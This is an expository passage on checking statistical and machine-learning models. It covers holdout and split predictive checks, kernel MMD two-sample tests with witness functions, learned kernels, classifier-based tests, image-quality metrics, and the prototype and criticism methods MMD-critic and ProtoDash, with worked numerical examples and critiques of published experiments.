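The holdout predictive check of Moran and colleagues generalises the comparison of ȳ with ȳ_new. The analyst fits the model to one part of the data, simulates replicated data from the posterior predictive distribution, and compares them with the other part. Moran and colleagues proved that the p-value is valid in large samples if the data are independent, the test statistic is approximately normal and some standard technical conditions hold. Li and Huggins (2022) independently developed the same check, which they call the "single"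 split predictive check, in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*.

Splitting the data can make a check much weaker. Suppose the ten fish counts are split into one half with 0, 0, 3, 4 and 4 and another with 0, 0, 0, 4 and 5. Fitting the Poisson model to the first half and counting zeros in the second gives a p-value of 0.04, while swapping the halves gives 0.26. Both are much weaker evidence against the model than the 0.0002 from the full data, and the choice between them is arbitrary. The problem is smaller with larger data sets, but a held-out check can never use a test statistic that depends on all the observations together.

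More data does not always restore the single check's power. Li and Huggins show that the check finds a fault reliably if the model cannot match the average value of the test statistic. If the model can match it, the power may level off as the sample grows. They fitted a Poisson model to counts with a mean of 2 and about 200 times the variance of a Poisson distribution with that mean, then used the mean as the test statistic. The single check detected the fault about 90% of the time, and larger samples did not improve that rate. The ordinary posterior predictive check almost never detected it. When the counts were less spread out than the model assumed, the single check had almost no power, because the held-out average was even closer to the prediction than expected.

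Their "divided" check solves this by splitting the data into many groups, running a single check within each, and testing whether the resulting p-values are uniform. Its power approaches 1 for faults of either kind. It needs a lot of data, since Li and Huggins recommend slightly fewer groups than the square root of the number of observations. With 5,000 observations, that means about 65 groups of 77, with half of each group used for fitting. This is practical for a Poisson model, and takes about as much computing in total as fitting the model once. For a neural network, it would mean training 65 networks on a few dozen examples each, and the result would be little help in understanding the original network.

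### Networks that memorise

Checking a model on its training data is most misleading when the model is flexible enough to fit that data almost perfectly. For example, a spam filter might give a probability of 0.999 to the recorded label of each of its 1,000 training emails, including 100 labels that are wrong. If we draw replicated labels from these probabilities, only about one in each set of 1,000 will differ from the recorded ones, so the filter will pass with almost any test statistic. If the filter is just as confident on new emails but wrong about one time in ten, it will make about 100 errors on 1,000 held-out emails, while its probabilities imply about one. With a misfit this large, the plug-in check's extra false alarms are a minor concern.

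Moran and colleagues produced the same effect in a regression with 100 coefficients and only 50 observations. A tight prior kept the coefficients small and the model predicted well, but a loose prior let it overfit. The posterior predictive check and two recalibrated versions of it passed the model however loose the prior was, while the holdout check rejected the overfitted models. The holdout check also detected overfitting that the posterior predictive check missed in a model of the topics in *New York Times* articles. Neither model is a neural network, but the regression shares the important feature of having more parameters than observations.

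### When held-out data were in the training set

The holdout check depends on the held-out data being new. If every held-out example was also a training example, the holdout check is the same as the ordinary check. In the normal example with training and held-out sets of equal size, if a fraction f of the held-out measurements are copies of training measurements, the difference between the two averages has variance 2(1 − f)/n instead of 2/n. With half of them copied, a correct model fails the 5% check only about 0.6% of the time, and the check is also less likely to catch an incorrect model.

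Contamination can even hide the fault in the plug-in check. If half the held-out measurements are copied from the training data, the variance of the difference falls to 1/n, the value the plug-in check assumes, so the check's false-alarm rate is exactly 5%.

If a model memorises its training data, including that data in the test set hides errors. Suppose a spam filter gets 10% of new emails wrong but makes no mistakes on emails it trained on. If half the emails in the test set come from its training data, its measured error rate will be 5%. Near-copies of training emails can have a similar effect, so removing exact duplicates may not be enough.

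Someone who trains a model can set test data aside from the start. Outsiders often can't tell what a language model was trained on, and any test set published online may have ended up in the training data. Outsiders can use text written after training ended, but then a failed check may mean either that the model doesn't match its training distribution or that the world has changed since.

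## Can a test find the failure by itself?

New data make a check fairer, but someone still has to choose the test statistic. Counting zeros helped in the fish example, but few people would know what to count in images. Lloyd and Ghahramani proposed searching a very large family of statistics for the one on which the model and the data differ most. They compared the real data with data simulated from the fitted model, using a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data came from the same distribution.

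Bruce Hill's warning about freely chosen statistics applies to any such search. The remedy is to repeat the whole search many times on data with no real difference. The p-value is the share of those searches that find a difference at least as large as the original one.

### Kernels and the witness function

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two data points are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

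$$k(x, y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Identical points score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the points move apart. The width ℓ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar.

A kernel also defines a family of functions, which one can build by placing bumps of this shape at various points, some of them upside down, and adding them together. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the largest gap between the model's average and the data's average that any function in this family can produce, with a limit on the function's size:

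$$\text{MMD}(p, q) = \max_{f}\ \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[f(y)] \Big)$$

Here p is the model's distribution, q is the distribution of the data, and 𝔼 means an average. A computer does not have to try the functions one by one, because there is a formula for the best one. Apart from a scale factor, it is the witness function:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} k(x, y_j)$$

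The x_i are the m simulated points and the y_j are the n real ones. Each sum is a smoothed histogram, known as a kernel density estimate. The witness function is therefore positive where the model produces too many points and negative where it produces too few. The square of the MMD comes from the same similarities:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

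(The plus sign before the last term in Lloyd and Ghahramani's general version of this formula is a misprint.) If the two sets are alike, points are as similar across the sets as within them, so the three terms nearly cancel.

Suppose the model's samples are 0, 1 and 2, the real data are 0, 1 and 4, and ℓ is 1.

| Location | Average similarity to the model's samples | Average similarity to the data | Witness function |
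|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.54 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.29 | +0.29 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.34 | −0.29 |

The peak at 2 marks a value that the model produces too often, and the trough at 4 marks one that it fails to produce. The function is also positive at 1, where the two sets agree, because the kernel spreads the surplus at 2 over neighbouring values. MMD² is the average of the witness function over the model's samples minus its average over the data. The points at 0 and 1 cancel, which leaves (0.29 + 0.29)/3, or about 0.19.

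The p-value usually comes from a permutation test. The analyst pools the points, divides them at random into two new groups, recomputes MMD², and repeats this many times. In this example, the six points can be divided in only 20 ways, all of which give an MMD² of at least 0.19. The p-value is therefore 1, and the test gives no evidence against the model. A witness function nearly always has peaks and troughs, even when the model is correct, so it makes sense to look at the p-value before interpreting them.

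### The first experiments

The neural networks that Lloyd and Ghahramani examined in their 2015 paper are long obsolete, but their experiments are still a good guide to what the method can and cannot find.

Lloyd and Ghahramani began with the astronomer Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, two of which are far from the rest. They fitted a normal distribution, drew 1,000 points from it, and got a p-value below 0.001. The witness function had a trough in the centre of the data and a peak on each side, because the two outliers had stretched the fitted curve, making it too low in the middle and too high around it. They then refitted the curve without the outliers but kept them in the data for the test. The p-value rose to about 0.5, although the new model made the two outliers even less plausible.

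Lloyd and Ghahramani next trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network that can generate images, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They generated 3,000 images with the label of the intended digit held fixed. They then reduced the images to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and tested each digit separately. Every p-value was below 0.001. A witness function for images is hard to plot, so they displayed the digits nearest its peaks. The most obvious fault was that a "2" and a "3" looked much alike.

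The result might have come from one badly trained machine, so the researchers trained 1,500 machines from different random starting points and took a single image from each. The p-values were again all below 0.001, and the images at the peaks included a 0 labelled 7 and a 5 labelled 8. Because the test had not responded to the outliers in Newcomb's data, they concluded that these were consistent mistakes and did not come from a few unusual machines. That inference is reasonable, but the p-values show only that the distributions differ. The claim that the machines confuse digits is based on a handful of images, and a count of the mislabelled ones would have been stronger evidence.

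Deep belief networks, which have more layers, did better. The p-value was 0.150 for the digit 4 and 0.010 for the digit 7, but still below 0.001 for the others. The labels were now mostly right. But at the peaks, the 2s, 3s, 7s and 8s were "ghosted", with strokes that faded in and out. The digits at the troughs, which the network produced too rarely, showed no ghosting. Lloyd and Ghahramani suggested that errors in the network's top layers were spreading down to many pixels.

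Their last experiment adapted the test to regression by comparing real pairs of input and output with pairs that had the same inputs but simulated outputs. They applied this to four regression methods and 13 time series, using held-out data and correcting for testing many series at once. Other researchers have adapted kernel tests to check a classifier's predicted probabilities.

| Regression method | Series on which the model failed, out of 13 |
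|---|---|
| Linear regression | 11 |
| Gaussian process that assumes a smooth curve | 9 |
| Gaussian process that can learn repeating patterns | 8 |
| ABCD, which assembles a model automatically from simple parts | 4 |

The witness functions suggested reasons for some of the failures. The one for the smooth model of solar data had a narrow trough in a period when the measurements varied unusually little, while the model assumed the same amount of scatter throughout. Only ABCD could represent changing scatter, which Lloyd and Ghahramani thought explained its better results. One of ABCD's failures was on internet traffic data that seemed to have a hard lower limit, whereas the model assumed normally distributed scatter.

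Passing the test is weak evidence that a model is right. Linear regression passed on the airline and temperature series, with p-values of 0.34 and 0.44, although Lloyd and Ghahramani thought simple methods would clearly miss some of the structure in these data.

### What the kernel hides

One reviewer of Lloyd and Ghahramani's paper pointed out that the witness function is just the difference between two density estimates, and that the crucial question is which kernel to use. Lloyd and Ghahramani agreed that this needed more discussion. In principle, a test with a Gaussian kernel can detect any difference between two distributions, since their MMD is zero only if they are identical. But with limited data, the kernel determines which differences stand out from chance variation.

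The kernel's width ℓ matters most. If ℓ is 10 instead of 1 in the small example, 2 and 4 count as nearly the same value, and MMD² falls from 0.19 to 0.004 even though the model is no better. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that values of MMD² from different kernels are not comparable, so it compares kernels by their power, the probability of detecting a real difference. If the kernel is very narrow, hardly any two points count as similar, and the witness function becomes a row of spikes.

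Isolated outliers are hard to detect with any ordinary width. Moving the real data point from 4 to 400 would raise MMD² only from 0.19 to 0.22, because a similarity cannot fall below zero. If a model fits n data points well except for one outlier, the outlier adds at most about 2/n² to MMD², while chance variation is of the order of 1/n, so the outlier becomes harder to detect as the data set grows. Lloyd and Ghahramani did not consider this a failure, because a test sensitive to every kind of difference has little power to detect any of them. Detecting rare failures still requires another check. A predictive check on the most extreme measurement would have revealed the flaw in the second model of Newcomb's data.

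When data have many dimensions, density estimates also become so noisy that the peaks of the witness function may mean nothing. Lloyd and Ghahramani therefore reduced the number of dimensions first. They fitted five normal clusters to artificial ten-dimensional data in which one cluster had heavier tails than a normal distribution. After reduction to two dimensions, the p-value was 0.05 and the witness function clearly identified the heavy-tailed cluster. However, this approach would miss a fault that shows only in the discarded dimensions.

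### Learning what to compare

Instead of guessing a kernel, an analyst can learn one from the data. Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, chose the kernel that gives the test the most power. For large samples, they showed that

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{MMD}^2}{\sqrt{V}} - \frac{c}{m\sqrt{V}}\right)$$

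where V is the variance of the estimate of MMD², c/m is the value that the estimate must exceed for the test to reject the model, and m is the number of points in each set. As before, Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable. The first term dominates when m is large, so the best kernel has the highest ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation. Choosing the kernel with the highest MMD² is worse, because that kernel's estimate may also be very noisy. The analyst must choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on another, or the p-value will not be valid.

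The common rule is to set the width to the median distance between points. Sutherland and colleagues showed its weakness on two data sets, each a grid of 25 well-separated clusters, which were round in one set and stretched in the other. The median distance reflects the spacing of the grid, so the rule always gave a width too large to reveal the shape of a cluster.

Sutherland and colleagues then criticised a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images by competing with a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. Human annotators had been right only 52.4% of the time at distinguishing this network's handwritten digits from real ones. The researchers turned every pixel black or white to make the task harder, then learned a kernel with a separate weight for each pixel. With this kernel, no p-value was above 0.001 in 100 repetitions of the test. At the 1% level,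 a Gaussian kernel detected the difference in 57% of repetitions when its width was learned and 42% when its width was set by the median rule.

The learned kernel also helps to locate the fault. The pixels with the largest weights lay around the outside of the image and along a vertical line in the centre. The witness function indicated that the network made slightly too many digits shaped like a slash and too few upright 1s. The proportions of the ten digits matched the real data, so the network did not make too few 1s overall. Someone looking at the images one at a time would be unlikely to notice the imbalance, because nothing is wrong with any single image.

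A weight for each pixel still treats every region of the data the same way. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to extract features and applied a simple kernel to them. The resulting kernel can be sensitive to different things in different regions. On nine clusters, each stretched differently, it had more power than any Gaussian kernel.

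### A few chosen locations

Another approach is to give up the full witness function and look at it in only a few places. Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*, note that a witness function becomes difficult to plot in more than two dimensions, and that its peaks are not necessarily the best places to tell two distributions apart. A peak may be high but noisy. With a single location v, their test statistic is essentially a squared t-statistic:

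$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\,\bar z^{\,2}}{s^2}, \qquad z_i = k(x_i, v) - k(y_i, v)$$

The average z̄ of the z_i is the value of the witness function at v, and s² is their variance. The method uses half of the data to find the location v that makes the test statistic largest, then runs the test on the other half.

Their examples compare pairs of real data sets, but the method works the same way when one set comes from a model. In one example, they compared machine learning conference papers on Bayesian inference with those on neuroscience, representing each paper by its use of 2,000 words. The test detected the difference in every trial. The words that most often had large values at the chosen location included "spike", "markov", "cortex" and the less helpful "iii". For photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the average location emphasised the nose, the upper lip and the lines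 beside the mouth.

These results are easier to read than a density estimate in 2,000 dimensions, but the test can miss differences away from the selected locations. *Semiparametric Efficient Test for Interpretable Distributional Treatment Effects* (2026) applies the same idea to treatment effects and states that its test has power against differences visible at the selected locations.

### Training a classifier to tell the difference

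Instead of using a kernel, an analyst can train a classifier to distinguish simulated data from real data, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests for GAN Evaluation and Causal Discovery*. The analyst labels simulated examples 0 and real examples 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than chance, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. The examples that the classifier labels correctly with the most confidence show where the distributions differ.

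This turns out to be an MMD test with an unusual kernel. Suppose the classifier gives each point a score g, which is positive if the point looks simulated. Liu and colleagues define a kernel that equals 1/4 when both points have positive scores and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{MMD} = \tfrac12\,\big|\Pr(g(x) > 0) - \Pr(g(y) > 0)\big| = \big|\text{accuracy} - \tfrac12\big|$$

where x is a simulated point and y a real one. The formula also reveals a weakness of the test. It treats a barely positive score the same as a very high one, which wastes information. Comparing the average scores of the two groups avoids this.

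Powerful tests can detect differences that nobody cares about. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a series of adversarial networks on photographs of bedrooms and faces. When they ran their tests on the raw pixels, the tests distinguished generated images from real ones almost perfectly for every network, whether its images looked good or terrible, because all of the networks left tiny artefacts. The tests ranked the networks sensibly only when run on features from a network already trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

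### Features from another network

Comparing images by the features of a pretrained network is now common, and the choice of features can reverse the result. *Rethinking FID*, by Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, compared a text-to-image model with a deliberately weakened version that did fewer refinement steps. Human raters saw the two models' images for 1,633 prompts and preferred the full model 92.5% of the time and the weaker one 6.9% of the time.

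| Measure (lower is better) | Features | Full model | Weakened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | Inception | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| Kernel Inception Distance (KID) | Inception | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | CLIP | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID, the most popular measure, compares only the means and covariances of the features, which don't fully describe the features' distribution because it isn't normal. Jayasumana and colleagues constructed distributions that were increasingly far from normal but had the same mean and covariance, and FID's formula gave a distance of zero every time. But KID and CMMD still disagree, even though both are versions of squared MMD. They use different kernels and features. KID's features come from Inception, which learned to sort about a million images into 1,000 categories, and CMMD's come from CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with captions.

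This comparison covered only two versions of one model, so it does not prove that CLIP features are always better. Liu and colleagues warn that borrowed features work only if they capture the difference between the two distributions, which is hard to know in advance. Ignoring pixel artefacts makes sense if the goal is attractive pictures, but not if it is detecting fakes.

### Power with little data

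Learned kernels need training data. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the main methods using the same total number of examples for each. In the image tasks, one set contained a single kind of image, and 10% of the images in the other set were of a different kind. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each test detected the difference at the 5% level. The first column gives the number of examples from each set used for training. The same number of further examples was used for testing.

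| Task | Gaussian kernel, learned width | Deep kernel | Classifier scores | Ten widths combined | AutoTST | Best new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8s among 3s (200) | 26 | 15 | 12 | 31 | 42 | 67 |
| Scans of right lungs among left (200) | 26 | 18 | 12 | 44 | 64 | 97 |
| Ankle boots among sneakers (100) | 21 | 13 | 4 | 50 | 39 | 73 |
| Artificial clusters in ten dimensions (2,000) | 49 | 31 | 55 | 70 | 83 | 96 |

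The deep kernel did worse than a plain Gaussian kernel on all four tasks, probably because it has far more to learn from the same few examples. MMDAgg, which combines kernels of ten different widths, requires no training and did better than either. AutoTST uses automated machine learning to fit a witness function directly.

For the new test, English and colleagues train one noise-removing network on each data set, add noise to held-out examples, and measure how well each network restores them. If the data sets come from the same distribution, neither network should have an advantage on either set. The last column shows the best of four versions of the test. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the best version varied from task to task and an analyst has to choose one before seeing the results. On the clothing images, two of the four did worse than MMDAgg at every sample size.

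*Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) also learns a flexible witness function on one part of the data and tests it on another. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) combines several tests by ranking each test's result among its results on permuted data, which avoids comparing MMD values across kernels.

The size of a misfit can matter more to an analyst than whether it exists, so a more powerful test is not always what they need. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) develops a test of whether two distributions are within a chosen distance of each other. The test rescales the MMD by the size of the two averages being compared. When the chosen distance is zero, it becomes an ordinary two-sample test, and in that setting the rescaled MMD had more power than the original with all four kernels tried.

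### From a p-value to particular examples

A learned test can be as hard to understand as the model it criticises. One solution is to score each example's contribution to the result. (MMD-critic, a method from 2016, uses the witness function to select real examples that a set of prototypes represents badly.) Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, delete one example at a time and record how much the test statistic falls:

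$$\text{score}(x_i) = S(X, Y) - S(X \setminus x_i,\ Y)$$

X and Y are the two data sets, and S is based on the distance between their average features in a pretrained network. A positive score means the example makes the data sets look more different. The score uses the same deletion as attribution, but measures its effect on a test result instead of a model's prediction.

They tried this on 200 images of squares and a second set of 160 ellipses and 40 squares. The ellipses mostly had positive scores and the squares in the second set mostly negative ones, as they should. With photographs of healthy and diseased retinas, scores tended to rise with the severity of the disease. They also report that the p-value rises when they remove the highest-scoring images, but this is weaker evidence, since the scores were chosen to measure that effect. For individual images, they trace the test statistic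 back to regions of the picture. On brain scans they had grouped by hippocampus size, the resulting heat maps highlighted the hippocampus and the area around it.

English and colleagues score individual examples without deleting anything, by comparing how well the two networks restore each one. They tested the scores on artificial data in which about 50 of the 500 points in one set were corrupted, using simpler fitted models in place of networks. They then looked at as many top-ranked points as there were corrupted ones. When the corrupted points formed a new cluster, 89% of these top-ranked points were corrupted, against 10% for a random ranking. When the corruption stretched an existing cluster, the figure fell to 38%, because many corrupted points were indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

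The p-value applies only to the comparison between the two sets. As English and colleagues point out, limiting the number of false alarms among individual examples would require a further procedure. Their test also has no power if both fitted models miss the same feature of the data and end up identical.

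## Can a few chosen examples explain a failure?

A few photographs are easier to understand than a witness function in 2,000 dimensions. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced MMD-critic, which uses the MMD to choose such examples. It summarises a data set with a few real examples called prototypes, each of which represents many others, and then adds criticisms, which are real examples that the prototypes represent badly. They took the idea of criticism from Bayesian model criticism, with the prototypes in place of the fitted model. In a talk about the method, Kim and colleagues argued that people over-generalise from typical cases, so a good summary has to show the minorities as well as the majority.

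### Choosing the examples

From n examples, MMD-critic looks for the set S of m prototypes with the smallest MMD to the whole data set. Minimising the squared MMD is the same as maximising

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term is high when the prototypes resemble much of the data, and the second penalizes prototypes that resemble one another. There are usually too many possible sets to try them all, so the method greedily adds one example at a time, always choosing the one that gives the highest J, and never removes any.

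The criticism examples come from the witness function f, here the average similarity to the data minus the average similarity to the prototypes. A positive value marks a place that the prototypes under-represent, and a negative value marks one that they over-represent. A second greedy search then looks for a set C of criticism examples that maximises

$$\sum_{l\in C} |f(x_l)| + \log\det K_C$$

where K_C is the matrix of similarities between the examples in C. With a Gaussian kernel, the second term is close to 0 when these examples have little in common, and falls without limit as two of them become identical. It keeps the method from choosing the same oddity several times.

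Suppose the data are 1, 2, 2, 3, 8, 9, 10, 15, 16 and 30, the kernel is Gaussian with a width of 1, and the analyst asks for two prototypes. The greedy search picks a 2 and then the 9.

| Remaining values | Average similarity to the data | Average similarity to the prototypes | Witness function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other 2 | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| 15 and 16 | 0.16 | 0 | +0.16 |
| 8 and 10 | 0.17 | 0.30 | −0.13 |
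| 30 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.07 |

The values 15 and 16 score higher than 30 because each has a neighbour. Most outlier detectors would rank 30 first, but MMD-critic gives more weight to an underrepresented group than to a single stray point. Once it has chosen 15, choosing 16 would add a similarity penalty of 0.46, so it chooses other values instead.

But the other 2, an exact copy of a prototype, has the highest absolute score. Each of the two prototypes carries half the weight, which is more than the share of the data around 2. The formula therefore makes this 2 the first criticism example, although a viewer would learn nothing new from it.

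The results also depend on the number of prototypes. If the analyst asks for three, the greedy search adds the value 15 as a prototype, and the top criticism example becomes 30. So the same value can be a criticism example in one summary and a prototype in another, even though the data are the same.

### When the guarantee applies

A greedy search can go wrong, because the best pair of prototypes need not include the best single one. Kim and colleagues give a guarantee that depends on a property called submodularity, which means diminishing returns. A function F of sets is submodular if adding an example x to a small set S raises F at least as much as adding it to any larger set T that contains S:

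$$F(S\cup\{x\}) - F(S) \;\ge\; F(T\cup\{x\}) - F(T)$$

If F is also zero for the empty set and never decreases as the set grows, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best value possible for a set of that size. Gao (2017), in a presentation of the paper, adds that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP.

Whether J has these properties depends on the kernel. Kim and colleagues prove that it does if every example has the same similarity k* to itself and every pair of different examples satisfies

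$$0 \le k(x_i,x_j) \le \frac{k^*}{n^3+2n^2-2n-3}$$

This condition is extremely strict. For the ten values above, no similarity could exceed 0.00085, but the similarity between 1 and 2 is 0.61. For the 7,291 training images in one of the paper's experiments, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹² times k*. With a Gaussian kernel, even the two most similar images would have to be more than seven kernel widths apart. Xplique, an open-source library that includes MMD-critic, recommends the Gaussian kernel, saying it meets the condition, but it does so only if the kernel is narrow enough.

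With a kernel that narrow, the choice of prototypes hardly matters. The similarity between any two different examples is close to zero, so J is almost exactly k*(2/n − 1/m) whichever m examples are in S. For the 7,291 images, swapping one set of prototypes for another of the same size would change J by less than a hundred-billionth of k*. J is also negative when the prototypes make up less than half the data, but it is 0 for the empty set. J therefore falls when the search adds its first prototype, and the 63% guarantee can apply only to improvements after that.

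The greedy search is a sensible heuristic, but it has no useful guarantee in practice. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) more cautiously calls the objective "approximately submodular".

### Prototypes with weights

*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) removed the condition on similarities by giving each prototype its own non-negative weight. Adding a prototype never makes the summary worse, because its weight can be zero. The method works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, including a Gaussian of any width.

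The new objective is only "weakly submodular", so its guarantee is weaker. A greedy search achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, where γ measures how nearly the objective has diminishing returns. This is the familiar 63% if γ is 1, and 39% if γ is 0.5. The provable value of γ can be close to zero when the data contain near-duplicates. ProtoDash is a faster variant with an even weaker guarantee, but in experiments it did about as well as the slower search.

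Weights also correct the odd result in the ten-value example. The prototypes at 2 and 9 get weights of about 0.32 and 0.22 instead of 0.5 each. The witness function is then zero at the other 2, and its highest values are at 15 and 16, followed by 30. ProtoDash uses this same quantity to pick its next prototype, so the worst-represented example would be chosen next. For criticism examples, Gurumoorthy and colleagues suggest those farthest from the prototypes or with the lowest weights. They compared these with MMD-critic's only by eye and judged their own misshapen 0s "visually much worse", which is a good result for criticism examples.

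ProtoDash's ability to choose prototypes from one data set to represent another is more useful for studying failures. Gurumoorthy and colleagues had it choose from 1,500 mixed handwritten digits to represent a target set containing only images of a single digit. It picked almost nothing but that digit, whereas MMD-critic's selection did not depend on the target set. They also looked for a retailer's regular customers who best represented its loyalty-scheme members, and 83 of the top 100 joined the scheme the following year. An analyst could use the inputs that a model gets wrong as the target set and find the training examples that best represent them. Those examples would describe the errors, but would not show that the examples caused them.

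### Evidence that the examples help

Kim and colleagues tested the prototypes by using them to classify images from USPS, a collection of 9,298 handwritten digits. The classifier gives each new image the label of its nearest prototype. Its error rate was similar to or lower than that of classifiers built with two established methods of choosing prototypes, and MMD-critic was especially good at choosing the first few prototypes. The experiment did not test the criticism examples, because the classifier does not use them.

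Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2017) tested criticism examples numerically in *MARGIN*. Their method links each example to its nearest neighbours in a graph. For each example, it removes the example and its neighbours from the data, then computes the MMD between the remaining data with and without the example. An example whose result differs sharply from its neighbours' is a criticism example, while prototypes come from regions where the results vary smoothly. They then trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on criticism examples alone. It made far more errors on new USPS images when trained on MARGIN's examples than when trained on MMD-critic's.

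They counted this in MARGIN's favour, because criticism examples should be poor guides to ordinary data. That reasoning is weak, because a collection of blank or mislabelled images would do even better by this measure. A useful criticism example also has to be unusual in a way that someone can learn from.

The dog photographs in the 2016 paper are more persuasive on this point. Kim and colleagues used a pretrained network to convert each picture of two breeds into 2,048 numbers, then applied MMD-critic. The prototypes were reasonable portraits. The criticism examples included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes, which portraits plainly would not represent.

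Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study with four men. Each man answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. In each question, he saw pictures of six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new picture to one of the groups. The groups appeared in four forms, one with the full set of pictures and three with an equal number.

| What participants saw | Correct answers (standard deviation) | Minutes per question (standard deviation) |
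|---|---|---|
| All the pictures, 100 per species | 56% (33) | 1.86 (0.67) |
| Randomly chosen pictures | 55% (38) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| Prototypes | 75% (41) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Prototypes and criticism examples | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 (0.80) |

Guessing would have been right 17% of the time, so even the random pictures helped. Participants did best with criticism examples, but took about a third longer than with prototypes alone. One participant said the criticism examples made it easier to find a group's defining features.

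The study is far too small to establish any of this. If the 72 scored answers were divided evenly among the forms, each had 18, and the advantage of adding criticism examples was about two correct answers. The number of participants is also uncertain, since the slides from Kim and colleagues' talk list three. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a reading group, questioned the small number of participants. He also asked what would happen without the diversity term, and how much the results depended on the network that processed the pictures.

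NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted the paper, published the reviewers' comments, which included two objections. One reviewer thought the search for criticism examples looked like outlier detection and complained that the paper did not compare it with any outlier detector. Another pointed out that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticism examples.

Both objections still matter. The ten-value example shows that MMD-critic and an outlier detector can rank examples differently, but not which ranking helps people more. Kim and colleagues listed a human experiment with outlier methods as future work. The pilot study does not settle the other objection, because its random pictures replaced the prototypes as well as the criticism examples. A test would need to compare prototypes plus MMD-critic's criticism examples with the same prototypes plus random pictures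 from outside the set. If the two did equally well, the benefit would come from showing variety, and the witness function would be unnecessary.

### A summary is not a model

A bigger problem for explaining a trained model is that neither MMD-critic nor the pilot study requires one. The method's criticism examples show where a handful of prototypes fail to represent a data set. If one team trains an excellent classifier on a set of photographs and another trains a useless one, MMD-critic run on the pixels will choose the same examples for both. Khanna and colleagues noted in 2018 that no one had yet extended the method to explain a model.

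The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) found that most methods choose prototypes without using a model. The simplest remedy it describes is to run the model on the chosen prototypes and criticism examples and look for mistakes. Testing unusual inputs this way takes little effort, and a wrong answer on a prototype would be alarming because many other inputs resemble it. But the examples are still chosen without using the model, so they may miss its worst failures.

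**Similarity inside the model.** Another possibility is to measure similarity by the model's internal features, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. Two photographs are then similar if the network represents them similarly, whatever they look like to a person. Xplique can run MMD-critic in this way, and *TraNCE* (2025) uses the method's prototypes to illustrate visual concepts found inside an image classifier. (Khanna and colleagues used a different model-based similarity, which comes from the gradients of the parameters.)

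Chosen examples could reveal a failure in which the network represents an input differently from others of its kind. In MARGIN, Anirudh and colleagues linked photographs of tabby cats and Great Danes by their features in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and looked for images whose neighbours had different labels. In the examples they display, the animal's face was hidden or its body was contorted. One possible explanation, which could be tested, is that the network relies on faces to separate the two classes. However, MARGIN scores images using their true labels, not the network's predictions, so it finds where the network's features mix the classes, which may not be where the network makes errors.

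Criticism examples will miss a mistake if the network represents the misclassified image as a typical one. For example, if a network represents a husky in the snow just as it represents a wolf, the husky will sit among many wolves that the prototypes represent well, so the witness function will be small there. It is also hard to tell whether a criticism example is an unusual photograph or an ordinary one that the network represents strangely. Kim and colleagues' dogs in costumes could be either, since the features came from a network. Repeating the search with another network's features would help to tell which.

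**Groups that the model creates.** For the USPS digits, Kim and colleagues tried a kernel that sets the similarity of two images to zero if their labels differ. An analyst could use the same kernel with a model's predicted labels. MMD-critic would then summarise all the images that the model classifies as a 3, or all the emails that a filter classifies as spam.

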